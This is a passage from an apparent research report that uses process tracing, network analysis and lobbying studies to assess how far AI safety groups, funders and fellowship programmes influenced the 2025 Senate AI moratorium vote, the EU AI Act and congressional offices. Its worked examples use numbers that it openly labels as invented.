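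Opposition from the states grew over the same weeks. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* counts 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's most vocal Republican critic, nevertheless reached a compromise with Cruz on the evening of Sunday 29 June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*. The compromise cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, such as those on child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's likeness without consent.

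The sources allow an hour-by-hour account from Monday morning. The Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025) logged events on the Senate floor minute by minute. Nguyen reconstructed the rest for The Verge in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, partly from messages that lobbyists sent her during the day. She relied heavily on Steve Bannon, the broadcaster and former Trump adviser, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, who both claimed credit for the victory.

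| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 30 June, 8 a.m. | Davis asks Bannon to give the first hour of his show, *War Room*, to attacking the compromise | Nguyen |
| Later that morning | Bannon phones Blackburn and offers his audience's support | Nguyen |
| By 2 p.m. | A tech lobbyist hears that Blackburn will try to remove the moratorium | Nguyen |
| About 6 p.m. | Bannon announces that Blackburn has left the deal, while a Republican aide says she hasn't | Nguyen |
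| 8 p.m. | Blackburn confirms that she has left it | Nguyen |
| 9 p.m. | She files an amendment to remove the moratorium with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat; the Republican Susan Collins later joins them | Nguyen |
| Tuesday 1 July, 1–3 a.m. | Republicans wait for a rumoured statement from Trump, which never comes | Nguyen |
| 4:04 a.m. | Cruz speaks about AI | Senate Daily Press Gallery |
| 4:09 a.m. | Voting on Blackburn's amendment opens | Senate Daily Press Gallery |
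| 4:24 a.m. | The amendment passes by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis against | Senate Daily Press Gallery |
| 12:02 p.m. | The Senate passes the whole bill by 51 to 50, on the Vice President's vote | Senate Daily Press Gallery |

The contest was much closer than the final vote. Democrats and their allies had 47 votes, and the Republicans Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had already come out against the moratorium. Blackburn made 50, but an amendment fails on a tie, so Collins probably cast the deciding vote. In messages from that evening, collected in the post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, reporters estimated that there were three likely Republican opponents, which fits this count. The other 48 Republicans who voted for the amendment, including Cruz, joined a side that had probably already won. An explanation of the result therefore has to cover what happened to one or two senators between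 Sunday evening and Monday night.

### Testing the rival explanations

Blackburn's break with Cruz is the turning point, so the other explanations mostly have to account for it. The table lists what a researcher could have asked of each explanation before looking at the evidence.

| Explanation | Hoop test | Possible smoking gun |
|---|---|---|
| Republican governors and attorneys general | They objected before Republican senators moved | A staff note that ties a senator's switch to a governor's call |
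| Child-safety and creators' groups | They attacked the compromise before Blackburn left it | Blackburn asks Cruz to delete the words they had singled out |
| Populist broadcasters | They reached Blackburn before she switched | A message from her that morning that gives their support as her reason |
| Senate procedure | The rules altered the text or made the vote possible | A ruling against the provision |
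| AI safety groups | They reached Blackburn, Collins or someone who influenced them | Their wording in a letter or broadcast that came before the switch |

The explanation that credits governors and attorneys general passes its hoop test easily. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Republican opponents valued their own states' AI laws and worried about losing the broadband grants. But the governors had objected before Sunday's compromise, and on Monday morning the moratorium still seemed to have the votes. Their opposition explains why the provision was vulnerable, and perhaps why so many Republicans abandoned it once it was losing, but it doesn't explain the timing.

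The evidence of influence is better for child-safety and creators' groups. IAPP's *A view from DC*, published by an association of privacy professionals, says a letter from 130 organisations appears to have sparked Blackburn's reversal. The compromise protected state laws only if they didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and the signatories warned that this wording could still doom laws protecting children. Blackburn left the deal when Cruz refused to remove the wording. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) also reports that groups seized on a loophole they said would end Tennessee's protections for children and artists.

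If IAPP is right, this comes close to smoking-gun evidence, because Blackburn objected to the same few words as the letter. But her own staff could have spotted the problem, and IAPP hedges its account with "appears". A researcher would want to know exactly when her office received the letter, since lobbyists had heard of her change of mind by 2 p.m. on Monday.

Bannon and Davis also pass the timing test. Davis says that 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times, or about 170 contacts per Republican senator if all of them went to Republicans. However, Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator to leave the deal.

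Blackburn and Davis named the same three causes, but this is only straw-in-the-wind evidence for his influence. Blackburn said in her statement that the provision could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Davis told Nguyen that AI companies wanted to steal copyrights, harm children and silence conservatives. He was speaking afterwards, however, and IAPP describes the three causes as long-standing priorities of Blackburn's, so she would probably have used those words whoever had called her.

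Procedure had a large indirect effect. The parliamentarian did not rule against the moratorium under the Byrd Rule, but the rule had led Cruz to attach it to broadband money, which let opponents warn that states risked losing their share of a $42 billion programme. The budget process also let the moratorium's supporters avoid the usual 60-vote threshold and let any senator force a vote on an amendment. But the rules were the same on Sunday and Monday, so they can't explain why the majority disappeared in between.

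### What AI safety groups contributed

Safety groups publicly opposed the moratorium. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* mentions AI safety advocates, alongside state and local lawmakers, as critics of the moratorium. Safety groups also supplied legal analysis. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* used a summary by the Institute for Law & AI to explain late changes to the text. Senate staff may have used the same summary, which would be a typical legislative subsidy, but a journalist's use of it isn't evidence that they did.

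Axios, the Associated Press and Nguyen together named dozens of people and organisations in their reconstructions, but none credited a safety group with persuading a senator. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, told Nguyen that events had basically happened as Davis and Bannon described.

Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that the chance of three such accounts leaving safety groups out is 0.3 if the groups were necessary and 0.8 if they weren't. A prior belief of 0.3 that the groups were necessary then falls to about 0.14. Treating each article as separate evidence of this strength would lower it to 0.02, but that would be a mistake because Nguyen and Associated Press both drew on Davis.

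Safety groups might also have had influence indirectly, by shaping what the populist right thought about AI. According to Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025), Bannon had recently called the leading figures in AI "the four horsemen of the apocalypse" on his podcast. Greene argued that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, which is close to a safety argument. But the reasons Bannon and Davis gave for fighting this provision were mostly about states' rights, children, copyright and the power of technology companies. Bannon's broadcasts are public, so a researcher could count how often he and his guests mentioned catastrophic risk on 30 June and trace where they got the arguments. If the subject barely came up, the case for indirect influence on this vote would look weak, though such influence might still matter for later votes.

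Several causes may each have been enough to change a decision. If either the letter or Bannon's call would have turned Blackburn on its own, removing just one of them changes nothing. Dahl's subtraction then gives each an influence of zero, although the moratorium might have passed without either. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier cites work by Sherry Zaks on the same problem, which showed that rival explanations need not exclude each other. In such a case it is sensible to estimate the combined influence of the letter and the call, and to admit that nobody can divide it between them.

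Researchers can check the times of the votes, the text of the amendment and the signatures on public letters, but not what Bannon said to Blackburn or when she made up her mind. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so they can't demand her office's emails. Davis also says he texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral. Trump said nothing specific about the ban, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), but he may have stayed silent because he wanted the whole bill to pass. White House records open to public requests only five years after a president leaves office, so outsiders probably can't test Davis's claim before 2034.

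### Tracing the EU compromise of December 2023

Researchers studying the EU AI Act have more documents to work with, because the public can request records from the EU institutions. Wang's undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (2025), uses minutes of lobbying meetings, company position papers and successive drafts to trace how the rules for general-purpose models developed. A supervisor marked the thesis highly, but it has not been peer reviewed.

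Wang compares four versions of the text. In June 2022 the French presidency of the Council, which represents member states, proposed to apply some of the Act's high-risk duties to general-purpose AI. Google, Microsoft and several industry associations objected, and in December the Council put off the details until after the Act took effect. Lobbying of the European Parliament peaked in March 2023, with 67 registered meetings that month. On 24 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply. EU officials reacted angrily, and he backed down two days later. On 14 June the Parliament adopted a stricter text than the Council's, with no exemption for open-source models.

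In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a weaker version, with light duties for most models and heavier ones only for the most capable. Wang attributes the change to European companies such as France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which began to lobby hard in mid-2023 and won over their own governments. Mistral had only three registered meetings with members of the Parliament that year, fewer than the large American companies. If Wang is right, a study of meetings in Brussels would have missed the most important lobbying, which took place in Paris and Berlin.

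The timing fits, since the American companies had lobbied for a year without stopping the stricter text, and the concessions came after European companies joined in. But the American companies also wanted lighter rules, so the outcome suits both explanations. France and Germany may also have wanted to protect their AI companies without much prompting. Wang himself notes that Spain's Council presidency was about to end and that the European elections in June 2024 left little time for another attempt, so everyone had a reason to compromise.

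For the AI safety movement, the more interesting question is why any binding duties on the most capable models survived. Wang's list of stakeholders includes the EU institutions, the main member states, large multinationals and smaller European companies, but no civil society groups or scientists. A researcher who starts from that list can explain why companies got concessions, but will struggle to see whether anyone else limited those concessions. A fuller tracing would consider the influence of safety groups as a rival explanation and look for the groups' wording in the drafts that introduced the special category for the most capable models.

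Much of the public debate about this lobbying relies on Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that wants to restrict large technology companies' access to the EU institutions. It calculated that 66% of the meetings members of the Parliament held on the AI Act in 2023 were with corporate interests, as were 86% of the meetings held by senior Commission officials. Its earlier report, *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, argued that lobbying had led the Parliament and the Council to postpone the question of general-purpose AI.

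The group has an interest in finding that companies dominate, but anyone can check its count of the Parliament's meetings against the public register. Its conclusions are less secure, because meetings measure access rather than influence, and the busiest month of lobbying came three months before the Parliament's strictest text. Wang's total of 287 meetings, two thirds of them with industry, comes partly from the same group, so it doesn't independently confirm the group's count.

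Corporate Europe Observatory also used a freedom of information request to obtain 134 pages of proposed changes to the Act that Meta had sent to EU governments. These may be more useful than the meeting counts because a researcher could compare them with later Council drafts. Any distinctive phrase that appeared first in Meta's document and then in a draft would be smoking-gun evidence that Meta influenced that clause.

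### One case, flattering stories and missing records

A single case such as the moratorium vote can't show how often advocates win. Joachim Blatter, in *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, describes the aim of such work as "possibilistic generalization", which roughly means showing that a set of causes can produce an outcome. The moratorium case shows that a Republican senator can leave a deal within a day under pressure from her own side.

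Similar cases can also test the explanation. In November 2025, supporters of preemption tried to put it into a defence bill with the Trump administration's open backing (UnHerd, 2025). Congress left it out. If Trump's silence had been essential to the defeat in July, the second attempt should have gone better. The comparison is imperfect because a defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, but it suggests that the breadth of the opposition mattered more than one presidential statement.

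Critics also say that process tracing depends on insiders, who tell flattering stories. Bayes' rule can account for this by comparing how likely someone would be to tell a story if it were true and if it were false. Davis would very probably claim credit whether or not he had been decisive. If the probability of his doing so is 0.9 if he was decisive and 0.8 if he was not, his claim raises a belief of 0.3 that he was decisive to only about 0.33. Blackburn's office would probably deny that a broadcaster had persuaded her whether or not one had, so its denial is equally weak evidence. Van Beek's statement deserves more weight because he credited people outside his own organisation. Blatter treats such "confessions" as one of the method's main types of evidence. But even Van Beek had some reason to be generous, since a safety group may want allies on the populist right.

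The losing side's account can be selective too. Cruz blamed the defeat on China, California's governor and left-wing groups, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, without mentioning the many Republican officials who had opposed him.

Official logs can correct some accounts. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* attributes Tillis's lone vote to a principle of voting against all amendments. But according to the Senate log, every Republican, including Tillis, had voted two and a half hours earlier to waive a budget rule so that an amendment on teachers could go ahead.

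Missing records are a harder problem. The absence of a document is evidence against a claim only if the document would probably exist and be available were the claim true. Phone calls leave no transcript, so the lack of one between a safety group and Blackburn's office means nothing. A joint letter lists its signatories, so if no safety groups signed the letter of the 130, that would be evidence against their influence, while their signatures would at least leave it possible. A researcher should therefore decide which records each explanation ought to have left, and ask for them early. Blackburn's staff could still say who first pointed out the words "undue or disproportionate burden", but they will remember it less well every year.

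## Networks, fellowships and the revolving door

Policy network analysis maps relationships among the people and organisations that work on an issue. These relationships often leave a record, while a phone call between a safety group and a Senate aide may not. The two people on the call may once have worked at the same think tank, or the same funder may have paid both their salaries. Critics of the AI safety movement use an informal version of this method when they describe a web of funders, fellows and researchers in Washington.

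### How to measure a network

A network consists of nodes (people or organisations) and the ties between them. A tie can be a job, a grant, a shared board member or two signatures on the same letter. Researchers have to decide which ties to count, because they differ in strength and direction. A grant goes from funder to recipient, whereas signing the same letter is a tie with no direction, between people who may never have met.

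The simplest measure, degree centrality, is the share of the other nodes to which a node has a direct tie:

C_D(i) = d_i / (n − 1)

Here d_i is the number of ties that node i has, and n is the number of nodes. Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others:

C_B(i) = [sum over all pairs j, k of g_jk(i) / g_jk] / [(n − 1)(n − 2) / 2]

In this formula, g_jk is the number of shortest routes between j and k, and g_jk(i) is the number of those that pass through i. The sum leaves out pairs that include i, and dividing by the number of remaining pairs keeps the result between 0 and 1. Someone with high betweenness can carry information between people who don't know each other, or withhold it.

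Suppose a funder's programme officer pays a fellowship director and a think-tank researcher, who also know each other. The researcher used to work with a Senate aide, who knows a company lobbyist from an earlier job. The last column of the table adds an unrecorded tie between the programme officer and the lobbyist, who once shared a house.

| Person | Ties | Degree centrality | Betweenness centrality | Betweenness with the hidden tie |
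|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme officer | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fellowship director | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Think-tank researcher | 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Senate aide | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Company lobbyist | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.08 |

The programme officer, the director and the aide have the same number of connections, or degree, but only the aide links the lobbyist to everyone else. Once the researcher accounts for the shared house, the aide's betweenness falls by five sixths and the programme officer's rises from zero to joint highest. Degree and betweenness measure opportunities for influence, so even a complete map of the network can't show whether anyone used those opportunities.

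### The network that Politico described

The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew out of a fellowship that Coefficient Giving ran when it was called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for that year's cohort. The organization listed 15 fellows in the first class, all working on AI or biosecurity.

Horizon then became a separate nonprofit. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles US tax filings, lists about $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Another $17.4 million came through three donor-advised funds, which pass on money for donors they don't have to name. Moskovitz and Tuna's share is therefore at least 39% and could be much higher.

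In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* presented Horizon as one part of a much larger network. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, then majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

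Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, and more than $15 million in 2023 to the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation. Critics, including the AI researcher Deborah Raji, said the network was drawing Congress's attention away from present harms such as bias. They also argued that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties. Its senior programme officer for AI policy, for example, sat on Anthropic's board.

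The revolving door usually refers to officials leaving government to lobby it, but in this network some people also moved from nonprofits and companies into government. Jason Matheny was CSET's founding director, then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, then became chief executive of RAND. In September 2023 he joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. Jeff Alstott also went from the Biden White House to RAND.

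The organisations and offices that Politico named did not dispute the main payments, but they disagreed about what the money bought.

- Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He did not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.
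- Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He also argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most.
- RAND and CSET said that funders did not control their research.
- Heinrich's office said that senior aides supervised its fellow. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing, and Rounds's did not reply.

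An early description of the programme complicates Horizon's answer. Until at least August 2022, it said the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also promised ideological diversity and said that fellows need not hold any particular worldview. A programme can attract people with similar concerns without testing their beliefs, and this one paid specifically for work on AI and biosecurity.

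A second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called the movement's growth in Washington "an epic infiltration". Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that many experts now recognised these risks and that Congress should weigh the arguments on both sides.

### What journalists have documented since

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members worry about catastrophic risk from AI, and many also support limits on chip exports to China. One Horizon fellow worked to support these limits at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched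 them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them.

The article's main legislative example is Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. But the Examiner notes that national security hawks favour export controls for their own reasons, so a Republican senator could easily have backed it without a fellow. Horizon again said that host offices direct its fellows' work.

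The best evidence that the wider network influenced a policy that took effect concerns President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that RAND had played a crucial part in drafting it. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had informed the coming order and new export controls. He had an obvious reason to tell his staff that their work mattered, and he did not claim that RAND had changed minds in the White House. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

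In April 2023 Alstott also emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of organisations that eBay's founder set up, and wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Later that year Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing, though Congress never enacted it. A researcher could look for distinctive wording that the proposal and the framework share. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also urged Congress to adopt licensing, so its inclusion in the framework doesn't show who suggested it.

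### Do the people in the network say the same things?

A discourse network links actors who make the same claims, so it shows what people argue for, which records of money and jobs don't. To build one, a researcher collects public statements, codes each as supporting or opposing a claim, and gives each pair of actors a tie whose strength is the number of claims on which they agree.

A discourse network, which links people who make the same claims, can look very different from a map of money and friendship. In the 2023 licensing debate, it would group Altman, Matheny, Blumenthal and Paul Scharre, a researcher at a think tank that also received Open Philanthropy grants, as supporters. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it looked "like picking winners", and Raji made nearly the same argument, objecting that only a few companies could comply. On this claim the discourse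 network links Clark to Raji, a leading critic of Open Philanthropy, although money and friendship placed Anthropic much closer to the funder.

That result weakens the idea that the whole network pushed a single policy on behalf of the companies around it. But one claim is a very small sample, and organisations often agree in public on a general aim while disagreeing about the means. Agreement is also weak evidence of coordination, because people can reach the same view independently. A researcher would therefore want to know when each actor first made the claim, and whether actors with financial ties to one another made it in quick succession.

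### Fellows and the industry's former officials

Horizon has more than 100 current and former fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), an announcement of the 2027 programme. Fellows serve for up to two years at a standard salary of $130,000. Over 90% of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. These figures come from the programme itself and cover think tanks and federal agencies as well as Congress.

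Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen calculated that people with federal experience made up 42% of the lobbyists at lobbying firms between 1998 and 2008 and brought in 56% of the revenue. At that rate, almost 130 of the 307 lobbyists whom six large AI companies employed in early 2026 would have held federal jobs, compared with the 15 fellows whom the Washington Examiner counted in Congress. The estimate is rough, because the percentage is old, comes from outside firms and covers every industry. The 307 lobbyists also work on taxes, antitrust and many other subjects.

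Comparing headcounts understates what fellows can do in one respect, because they already work in the offices where lobbyists have to ask for meetings. But fellows also have a supervisor who may want something else, while lobbyists can openly press for what their clients want. The imbalance in federal lobbying as a whole is larger. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) cites an estimate that companies and trade associations account for over 84% of federal lobbying spending, and groups devoted to an issue or ideology for 2%.

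### What a connection is worth

Former officials may earn more as lobbyists because of whom they know or because they are simply good at the job. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the two by studying former congressional aides whose old boss left office. A lobbyist who once worked for a senator loses that connection when the senator retires or is defeated, but keeps the same skills. In simplified form, the model is

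ln(revenue_it) = a_i + b × P_it + other factors

where revenue_it is the revenue of lobbyist i in a six-month period t, and a_i captures everything about the lobbyist that doesn't change, such as talent. P_it is the number of former bosses still in Congress. The other factors include trends affecting lobbyists with ties to the same party and chamber.

Former Senate aides who became lobbyists saw their revenue fall by 24% when the senator they had worked for left office. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at about $182,000 a year for a typical former aide in an earlier draft. Revenue did not decline before the departure, so it is unlikely that the lobbyist and the senator were both already losing standing. Three years later it was still down by about 20%. In the draft, the drop was 36% when the senator sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for Appropriations, while ties to members outside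 the most powerful committees made no measurable difference. The estimate for former House aides was small and uncertain overall.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared connections with expertise across the federal lobbying industry. They counted lobbyists who had donated to a legislator's campaign as connected to that legislator, and lobbyists who worked mainly on a few issues as specialists. When legislators moved to new committees, connected lobbyists tended to start working on the subjects those committees covered. Lobbying contracts were worth 8–10% more if someone on the team had a relevant connection, and 3–5% more if the team included a relevant specialist.

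Expertise still mattered, since about 26% of the specialists connected to a politician belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. Politicians seem more willing to hear from lobbyists of the other party who know the subject, which is encouraging for the AI safety movement, whose main asset is technical knowledge. But specialists from the opposite party made up only 7.6% of the lobbyists connected to a politician.

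Past employment and donations are both reasonable measures of a connection, but they can produce very different networks. When Bertrand and colleagues checked the other study's pairs of lobbyists and former bosses against donation records, they found only about 40% of them there.

Money can also buy access directly. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its members in their districts. All the prospective attendees were campaign donors, but the organisation revealed this only to a randomly chosen group of offices. According to a news report quoted on Election Law Blog, the organisation was CREDO, a liberal campaign group, and the attendees did not know they were part of an experiment. The member of Congress or chief of staff was available in 2.4%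 of the offices that thought they were meeting ordinary constituents, and in 12.5% of those that knew they were meeting donors.

Random assignment makes this the cleanest of the three designs, although the percentages represent only about a dozen senior meetings. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman suggest that much larger donors would gain access even more easily. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

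None of the three studies measured a change in policy. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of what clients gained, and infer only that clients expected to gain something. Access still has practical value because, as *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* notes, it can let a group take part in drafting and committee work. Fellows start with that kind of access, so the open question is how they use it.

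### From a desk in the office to a change in policy

The charge that fellowships steer policy depends on four premises:

1. The fellow works on AI policy.
2. The fellow brings ideas or skills that the office would otherwise have lacked.
3. The office therefore does something it would not have done.
4. That action changes a law or another government decision.

Many fellows work on AI, but not all do. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, told Politico that its AI fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and scientific research.

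Whether a fellow brings something new to an office depends partly on how similar the two already were. Horizon fellows decide which hosts to pursue, and most receive several offers. TechCongress, a comparable programme, encourages fellows in its guide *How to host a fellow* to ask whether an office's priorities and politics match their own. The American Political Science Association's fellows also choose their own placements, according to its *Congressional Fellowship Placements*. A fellow who cares about AI risk will naturally look for an office that works on AI. All three of Schumer's allies had Horizon fellows, but they probably would have had them whether the fellows shaped the senators' views or were drawn by them.

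A fellow who shares an office's views can affect its work. In Hall and Deardorff's subsidy model, extra labour lets an office do more of what it already wanted. A researcher can test for this by listing each office's AI bills, letters and hearing questions from the two years before the fellow arrived. If an office was already asking about catastrophic risk, the fellow cannot have introduced the subject, but may have produced a better bill.

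Whether a fellow changed what the office did depends on how much discretion staff had. Heinrich's office said that the senator decides policy, which is surely true of the main choices. But a senator is unlikely to decide how a bill defines a safety incident, and whoever writes the first draft may settle it. Interviews could establish whether a supervisor asked for a particular clause, edited it or only approved it. If supervisors routinely rewrote fellows' drafts, the fellows had little discretion.

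Most bills don't pass, so the last premise is most often false. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.009

With these numbers, a single placement has less than a 1% chance of changing a policy. If 15 placements were independent, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

1 − (1 − 0.009)¹⁵ ≈ 0.13

Doubling the chance that the office acts differently, from 0.3 to 0.6, would raise the total to about 24%. A funder could reasonably pay for the programme at either figure, but a journalist who picked one fellow at random would almost certainly find no effect. The numbers also change with elections, because a fellow's idea is more likely to become law when the host office belongs to the majority party.

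### Missing ties

Friendships mostly don't leave records the way grants, jobs and board seats do. Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was once the roommate of Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Politico found these ties because it was investigating Open Philanthropy. Nobody has looked as closely for similar ties among the staff of Meta's lobbying office and the House leadership, so a network map built from press reports will make the safety movement look unusually close-knit.

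Starting from one funder's list of grants creates a similar bias. Every recipient on the list has a tie to that funder, so the funder will have a very high degree whatever its real importance. It would be fairer to start from the offices that handle AI bills and record everyone with a tie to each of them. But as de Figueiredo and Richter point out, American lobbying reports don't identify the legislators whom lobbyists contact, so company ties to individual offices are harder to find than fellowships. Senate offices must register a fellow with the Ethics Committee within 30 days and file a form every quarter. Researchers with access to those forms could at least list the fellows from every programme.

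Researchers can check a centrality ranking by adding or removing some ties at random and recalculating the measures. If a small change alters who looks most central, as the shared house did in the five-person example, they shouldn't rely much on the ranking.

### Comparing offices that got a fellow with offices that nearly did

Offices that host fellows differ from those that never wanted one, so comparing the two would mostly measure interest in AI. A better comparison group is the offices that offered a fellow a place and were turned down. They wanted the same kind of help at the same time, and often the same person. Horizon knows which offers its fellows received, and could give a researcher the list on condition that the names stayed private.

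The researcher would then count actions on frontier AI in each office, such as bills, amendments, letters and hearing questions, in the year before and the year after the placement:

effect = (H_after − H_before) − (R_after − R_before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that offices hosting a fellow went from an average of two actions on AI to five, while offices whose offer a fellow refused went from two to four. The fellows' estimated effect would be one extra action, because the other two would be attributed to rising interest in AI everywhere. The researcher should also use a list of the movement's demands, written beforehand, to record whether the extra actions supported them. Otherwise, a bill to help AI companies would count as evidence of the movement's influence.

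The most serious of several difficulties is the small sample. If the change in activity typically differs between paired offices by about three actions, a study would need around 70 pairs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of one action. With 15 pairs, it could reliably detect only effects larger than two actions. Adding other programmes would help. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes its 2026 class of 15 as its 16th cohort, so its past placements could supply many more pairs.

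Comparing Horizon's host offices with TechCongress's would also make it possible to separate the effect of technical help from any influence specific to Horizon. If both groups changed by the same amount and in the same direction, offices would be responding to technical help, whoever paid for it. If only Horizon's hosts moved towards the safety movement's demands, the critics would have a much stronger case. Fellows choose their programme as well as their host, though, so their own opinions could still explain part of the difference.

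Fellows may choose the offices most interested in AI, which would exaggerate the estimate of their effect. A researcher could reduce this bias by asking each fellow to rank their offers, then comparing only offices the fellow ranked almost equally. Better still, undecided fellows could choose by coin toss. An office that one fellow turns down may also recruit another. Dropping those offices would leave mainly the least interested ones, so the researcher should keep every office in its original group and accept a smaller estimate.

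Fellows' departures provide a second test, similar to the study of aides whose senators left. TechCongress doesn't place fellows in the same office in consecutive years, so some of its placements end for reasons unrelated to the office's interest in AI. If an office's work on AI drops soon after its fellow leaves, the fellow was probably responsible for part of it. If the work continues, the office may have wanted it all along, or may have hired the fellow, as the Senate Commerce Committee did with its Horizon fellow.

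## Separating the movement from allied companies and public opinion

A senator with a fellow in the office may also hear from Anthropic's lobbyists and worried voters, all asking for the same provision in the same month. If the provision passes, the safety groups, the company and the voters all get the same high preference attainment score, which can't show how much each contributed. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning the data fit several explanations equally well and more data of the same kind won't help tell them apart.

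### Twelve issues, only two of them useful

In the invented record below, safety groups, Anthropic and most voters agree on ten of 12 proposed provisions.

| Issue | Safety groups | Anthropic | Most voters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | For | For | For | Adopted |
| 8–10 | For | For | For | Rejected |
| 11 | For | Against | For | Adopted |
| 12 | For | Against | Against | Rejected |

The safety groups and Anthropic each got their way on eight issues, and the voters on nine. All three share the same seven wins from the first ten issues, so any evidence about who had influence comes from the last two. Anthropic's opposition was not enough to stop a provision on issue 11, and the safety groups' support was not enough to pass one on issue 12.

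Both outcomes match what voters wanted, but if each were a coin toss, voters would still win both a quarter of the time. The record also has no issue that voters supported and safety groups opposed or ignored, so we can't tell whether voters would have won issue 11 by themselves. Because the safety groups supported all 12 provisions, a regression could not estimate the effect of their support. Adding another 90 issues on which everyone agreed would not solve these problems.

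### When either ally would have been enough

Suppose a provision had the support of both the safety movement and Anthropic, and either one's support would have been enough to pass it. As with the letter and Bannon's call in the moratorium fight, Dahl's subtraction gives each an influence of zero, even though the provision would have failed if neither had supported it.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a joint result in 1953. Imagine the allies joining the campaign one at a time, in every possible order. Each ally's share is the average change in the result at the moment it joins:

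φ_i = sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of allies, |S| is the number of allies already in the campaign, and v is 1 if a given set of allies would get the provision passed and 0 if it would fail. The fraction in the first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the allies in S come before i.

The movement and Anthropic can join in two orders. Whichever joins first changes the result from 0 to 1 and gets the credit, so each has a Shapley value of one half, the average over the two orders. The table compares the two measures in four situations.

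| What the provision needed in order to pass | Movement's influence | Movement's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Either the movement or Anthropic | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both the movement and Anthropic | 1 | 1/2 |
| Voters, plus either the movement or Anthropic | 0 | 1/6 |
| The movement only | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the movement makes the difference in only one of the six possible orders, in which voters join first, the movement second and Anthropic last. The voters get two thirds of the credit.

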